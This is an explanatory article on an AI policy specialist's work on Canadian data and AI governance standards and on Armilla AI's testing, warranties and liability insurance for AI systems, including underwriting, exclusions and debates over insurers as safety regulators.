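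The collaborative also had trouble with participation, the problem Nonnecke and Dawson wanted governments to fix. Its consultants opened a survey on Indigenous views in January 2021, a year after its members chose the issues. The survey drew 36 responses and covered only ten of the 35 issues. Another 12 people gave interviews, and few participants came from Inuit or Métis organisations. The roadmap acknowledged these limits and recommended further work.

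The 2021 budget gave the Standards Council C$8.4 million over five years for data governance standards, plus C$2.3 million in ongoing funding, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne marks the launch of the Canadian Data Governance Standardization Collaborative* (2021). The AI Governance Tracker's *Standards Council of Canada's AI Program (AI and Data Governance Standardization)* lists a further C$8.6 million for AI standards.

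In 2023 the council extended the group's work to AI under a new name, the AI and Data Governance Standardization Collaborative. Dawson chaired it with Arora and Ashley Casovan, another AI policy specialist. In May 2025 the council and Statistics Canada opened an online hub to help small businesses find and use standards. In the national AI strategy of June 2026, the government promised to renew the council's AI funding and to build an "AI quality assurance ecosystem", which would increase demand for the kind of testing that Armilla sells. It is unclear how many of the 35 recommendations have led to a published standard.

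## Independent testing and insurance at Armilla AI

Dawson's main argument about AI in business is that companies buy AI products without testing them, and that they should require an independent evaluation before they buy. He made this argument in his answers to MIT Sloan Management Review's expert panel. The answers are undated, but three treat generative AI as a pressing concern for companies, so those three probably came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

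### Buying AI without testing it

One of the panel's statements was that responsible AI programmes effectively address the risks of third-party AI, meaning AI products that an organisation buys rather than builds. Dawson voted "agree", but much of his explanation supports the opposite view. He said the programmes helped once a tool was in use, through internal policies and technical controls. Before buying a product, however, he said many companies did no tailored assessment of it, because they lacked the expertise or because no policy required one. They therefore didn't know how reliable it was or what liability they were taking on.

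He also agreed that most programmes were unprepared for generative AI. He said most companies had not extended their usual supplier checks to AI, and many lacked the skills to test a language-model product against the range of things people might type into it. He proposed making an independent technical assessment part of those checks.

Dawson was neutral on whether mature programmes minimise AI failures, because companies had paid for policies and training but neglected testing. He was also neutral on whether companies invest enough in responsible AI. They were hiring risk specialists and adopting risk frameworks, but he said investment in AI capabilities "continues to vastly outstrip" investment in safety.

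Dawson's answer that most companies have yet to adapt their supplier checks to AI doesn't fit perfectly with another, that more investment in doing so is "common to all". He may have written them at different times, and he gave no survey figures for either, so they are probably best read as impressions from dealing with clients. He also strongly disagreed that responsible AI constrains innovation, citing the growing market for testing tools, which included Armilla.

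The basic argument is still plausible, because a supplier knows more about its product than the buyer does and has a reason to play down the faults. But if 500 companies buy the same product, it would be wasteful for each to commission its own evaluation. Dawson took up that problem in 2026.

### From evaluation software to insurance

According to Armilla AI's *About Armilla*, the company spent its first years testing other companies' AI systems for accuracy, robustness and fairness. Armilla says it has completed more than 500 evaluations. The company was founded in 2020, but Dawson has given 2021 as the founding date of its evaluation platform, which may be when the software was released. Armilla's team includes people from Element AI and the Responsible AI Institute, where Dawson had also worked.

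In 2023 Armilla joined the Lloyd's Lab, an accelerator for insurance start-ups, where it designed a product warranty and a liability policy. An early version of Lloyd's profile of Armilla described it as an assurance firm that hoped to become an insurance agent.

The warranty, which came first, lets an AI supplier promise a customer that its product will meet an agreed measure, such as accuracy, and insurers fund the compensation if it doesn't. One client was MKIII, whose model predicts loan defaults for credit unions from more than 4,000 variables about each borrower. Armilla AI first tested the model's accuracy, fairness and robustness, then issued a warranty that pays for verified losses if accuracy falls below a set threshold.

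AI liability insurance covers claims by other people, such as a customer who sues because a chatbot gave false information. In 2024, Lloyd's authorised Armilla to issue policies for insurers at Lloyd's, with sponsorship from the specialist insurer Chaucer. The liability policy followed in April 2025. Chaucer (2025) offered it to American clients with worldwide cover, and said it arose from demand for broader protection than the warranty gave.

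Armilla AI (2026) widened the policy in January 2026. It now covers:

- other people's financial losses from a model's errors
- claims over what a model produces, such as defamation or leaked trade secrets
- wrong decisions by AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence
- private data that a model discloses without any security breach
- damage to other people's property
- the cost of regulatory investigations, including fines where the law allows insurance for them.

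The policy pays up to US$25 million in total for each insured company and up to US$5 million for each model. Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex provide the insurance capacity. Chaucer has also invested in Armilla, so its praise for the company is not independent.

Chaucer and Armilla launched a joint package in February 2026 that keeps AI liability separate from cyber insurance. In Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026), Chaucer's head of cyber said that AI losses could distort policies that were never priced to cover them. The package includes rules for dividing a claim when, for example, a security breach and a faulty model both contribute to a loss.

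Dawson's job also seems to have changed. In late November 2026 Armilla listed him as head of distribution, the part of an insurance business that gets policies to customers, usually through brokers. The new title is closer to sales, though he was still writing about certification standards in July.

### Underwriting and exclusions

Underwriting is how an insurer decides whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. The underwriter estimates how likely a loss is and how large it would be. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, and the premium has to cover this loss plus the insurer's costs and a margin for uncertainty. A fire insurer can estimate both from long records of claims, but few such records exist for AI.

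Armilla says it can fill the gap with its own tests. Thaler (2025), in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*, quoted its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, as saying the company could "project out the probability of that model failing". Armilla's underwriters also use governance documents and a database of AI lawsuits, incidents and regulation. They accept audits, monitoring data and certificates from other firms.

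This evidence can affect whether a company gets cover. *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (Buckley, 2026) reports on a panel held by the trade association techUK on 11 February, where Dawson spoke. According to the panel's joint written answers, Armilla has turned down applicants with immature governance when it could not confidently assess the risks of their sector and use of AI. It often refers them to partners that sell advice or compliance software.

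The evidence can also affect the price. Armilla AI's *Let's Build the Market for Insurable AI Together* tells those partners that strong governance leads to lower premiums and better terms, but gives no example of a discount. How much insurers reward strong governance is therefore unknown, although it matters a lot for whether insurance makes AI safer.

An exclusion is a clause that removes a type of loss from an insurance policy. Older business policies mostly don't mention AI, so nobody knows whether insurers would pay for an AI failure. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Some policies that do mention AI pay very little. A broker quoted by the Financial Times gave the example of a US$5 million technology policy with a limit of US$25,000 for AI.

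Insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, as the law firm Fenwick noted in *The End of 'Silent AI'?*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cited a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages.

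Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't put it into every policy. Armilla's January announcement described exclusions spreading across the market. But in November, Armilla AI's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* acknowledged that most were "not in force yet".

The same text describes an older exclusion that can affect AI suppliers. Technology policies typically exclude liability that a company has taken on by contract. If a supplier promises in a contract to pay a customer's losses when its AI fails, that promise may be uninsured even if the policy never mentions AI.

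### A hypothetical chatbot policy

Suppose an American retailer wants cover for a chatbot that answers questions about returns. The example is hypothetical and its numbers are only illustrative.

1. The retailer's broker sends Armilla a description of the chatbot, its monitoring records and the rules for passing customers to staff.
2. Armilla tests the chatbot, which answers 95 per cent of questions correctly.
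3. The underwriter considers a specific failure, in which the chatbot promises refunds the retailer doesn't offer and customers bring a class action. The settlement would cost $900,000 and the legal defence $300,000. The retailer would pay the first $100,000 itself, leaving $1.1 million for the insurers.
4. The underwriter puts the chance of this at 2 per cent a year, so the expected loss is $22,000.
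5. The retailer agrees that staff will approve every refund. The chance falls to 1 per cent and the expected loss to $11,000, so Armilla can offer a lower premium.

The lower premium gives the retailer an incentive to improve safety, worth roughly $11,000 a year here. If paying staff to approve refunds costs $60,000, the discount alone won't persuade the retailer to do it. Armilla could have more influence by making staff approval a condition of cover, especially if the retailer's customers or lenders insist on insurance.

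It is less clear when the policy would pay. The Financial Times reported, in an article that Armilla reposted, *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), that the 2025 version paid only if the AI performed worse than the insurer had initially expected, for example by falling from 95 to 85 per cent correct answers. A single mistake was not enough. If the retailer's chatbot had stayed at 95 per cent and the false refund promises had been among the expected errors, that version would apparently not have paid.

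The 2026 policy may cover more. Armilla AI's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* describes a similar refund case in which the policy pays, with no mention of a fall in accuracy. But another of its examples involves an AI agent falling below a set measure, and elsewhere Armilla describes the cover as being for "underperformance". Armilla says cover depends on the wording of each policy, so a buyer would need to check before signing whether a claim requires a fall in performance.

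### The case for insurance as a safety incentive

Dawson made the general case with Griffin Wahl in a short article on Armilla's website. Dawson and Wahl (2026), in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, built on a paper by Miranda Bogen and Tina Park of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. Bogen and Park had argued that private insurers could help govern AI through what they agree to cover and the precautions they require. Dawson and Wahl's argument runs roughly as follows:

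1. Insurers need evidence before they accept a risk, and a company's good intentions don't count as evidence.
2. Records of past AI losses are thin, so much of the evidence has to come from tests, governance records and proof of safeguards.
3. Insurers can turn that evidence into prices and terms, with better ones for companies that measure and control their risks.
4. Many companies will need separate AI cover if their existing policies exclude it.
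5. Those companies therefore have a financial reason to make their AI safer, even where governments have not finished writing the rules.

Dawson and Wahl mention an exception to the fourth step. The largest AI developers may be able to pay for their own losses without insurance. The incentives would then apply to smaller firms that use the most powerful models, but not to the companies that build them.

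The argument also holds only if the insurers' evidence is a good guide to how safely a system behaves. If it isn't, companies will get better terms for good paperwork. Armilla sells both the testing and the insurance that Dawson recommends. Agents like Armilla usually earn commission on the policies they sell, while the insurers behind them pay the claims, so the agents have some reason to approve applicants. The insurers can withdraw their backing if losses mount, but that might take years.

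### The cyber insurance precedent

Two days before the article appeared, Dawson heard a serious objection at the techUK panel. Lukasz Szpruch, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, described research on cyber insurance, which was once expected to improve companies' security in much the same way. Assessing a company's security thoroughly was difficult, so insurers relied on superficial surveys. They also competed for customers, who often chose whichever insurer asked the fewest questions.

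This weakens the first step of Dawson and Wahl's argument. Insurers need some evidence, but a questionnaire may be enough for them to sell a policy. An insurer that requires testing can lose business to one that doesn't, at least until the less careful insurer has to pay large claims.

Armilla faces the same pressure. Its *AI Coverage to Help Your Clients Adopt AI* offers brokers "quicker quotes", less complexity and competitive commissions. The company earlier said that the assessment for its warranty "takes just a few hours". Software can run thousands of tests in that time, so a fast assessment can be thorough, but brokers may not be able to tell whether it is.

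Its rivals also rely on different kinds of evidence. Insurance Thought Leadership reported that AIUC puts a system through thousands of simulated attacks and certifies it before adding insurance, while Testudo bases its underwriting on AI lawsuits. Szpruch told the panel that pricing based on broad litigation trends was unlikely to make systems safer, presumably because a company's premium would depend little on its own precautions.

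Cyber insurance also deprived the market of the data it needed to price risk. Companies that feared lawsuits became reluctant to share information about breaches, and insurers often sent lawyers to investigate before technical staff. Szpruch wanted standard reporting of AI incidents, as in aviation, so that insurers and developers could learn from failures. He also said that the most advanced cyber insurers now scan clients' systems for weaknesses themselves. This gives some support to Armilla's approach, though cyber insurers took many years to adopt this practice.

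### When many systems fail together

Sue Turner, a governance consultant and non-executive director of an insurance company, pointed out that many companies build on the same few AI models, so an insurer may unknowingly cover hundreds of clients that could all suffer the same failure. Even rigorous testing of each client would not solve this problem.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 chatbots like the retailer's, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1.1 million claim in a given year. It should expect about one claim a year. If the failures are independent, fewer than one year in a thousand would bring more than five claims. But if every chatbot uses the same model and they all fail together, there is a 1 per cent chance of 100 claims, or $110 million, in a single year. The average yearly cost is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second.

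Armilla's US$5 million limit per model appears to apply within each client's policy. It would cap the loss from one client's chatbot but not the total across clients that share an underlying model.

Turner also questioned how well tests predict failure, citing Zillow, an American property company whose house-pricing algorithm worked in testing but lost $300 million when market conditions differed from its training data. Armilla's liability policy might not have covered this loss, because it was Zillow's own.

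A month later, Gemma Galdon-Clavell, who runs the AI auditing firm Eticas, made a related point in an interview with Dawson, *From Audit to Insurance* (Dawson, 2026). She said that most safety work happens early in development, when nobody can see how the system will affect people in use. Risks return when a company retrains a model or uses it for a new purpose. Eticas is a partner of Armilla and benefits from demand for audits, but the point is hard to dispute. For insurance, this means a test at the start of a policy needs regular follow-up.

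### Dawson's call for common evaluation methods

At the techUK panel, Dawson called for common methods that auditors and insurers could both use to assess AI systems. He said standards already existed for how an organisation should manage AI, but competing groups had different methods for testing the systems themselves.

Dawson (2026) announced in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* that Armilla had become a founding member of the Appia Foundation, along with OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Siemens and others. Appia writes detailed criteria for checking whether an AI system meets the standards and laws that apply to it. The announcement, from July 2026, is his most recent known public statement on the subject.

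Dawson compared this work to that of Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers helped to establish in 1894 to test electrical products. He acknowledged that AI, unlike electrical equipment, can change after release and behave differently from one use to another. An underwriter therefore has to work out how a particular system could fail, how likely that is and what it would cost. Dawson argued that insurers could not estimate that likelihood and cost from benchmark scores, governance policies or past lawsuits, and needed evidence of how the system behaves in use.

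He wanted a shared basis for comparing different assessments rather than one universal test. A supplier could then produce evidence once for its customers, regulators and insurers to all rely on, and 500 buyers would not have to pay for 500 evaluations. This would also answer part of Szpruch's objection, because an insurer that asked for good evidence would lose fewer customers if suppliers already had it.

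But nothing in the plan would stop an insurer from asking for less than the common criteria. Preventing that would probably require regulators, large buyers or the insurers' own financial backers to insist on them. Shared tests could also make correlated losses worse if they all missed the same fault. They might help insurers, though, if they required companies to disclose which underlying model they use.

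Several Appia members make the systems that its criteria would cover, and Dawson and Nonnecke had warned in 2022 about companies assessing themselves and dominating standards committees. Dawson responds that the foundation's host, part of the Linux Foundation, requires an open and neutral process. How much influence outsiders really have will depend on who takes part and how Appia makes its decisions.

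### Insurers in place of regulators

CSIS, a Washington think tank, agreed with Dawson that insurers have great power over AI, and called insurance the most important de facto regulator of its use in the United States. But it said insurers were "regulating by withdrawal", excluding AI risks instead of setting standards for companies to meet. A blanket exclusion gives a company no reward for testing its systems, because careful and careless companies both lose their cover. Such exclusions also create customers for Armilla, which could reward careful companies if it prices their risks accurately.

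Cristian Trout, writing for LawAI, a legal research institute, asked whether insurers would spread good safety practices or just use legal manoeuvres to shield clients from liability. Trout works for AIUC, a competitor of Armilla, so these doubts also exist inside the industry.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* concluded that insurers could promote safety but not entirely replace regulators. In the article, Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, warned that small European companies, which mostly use AI built by others, could lose out if insurers take the lead. If cover is too expensive or unavailable, those companies may decide not to use AI at all.
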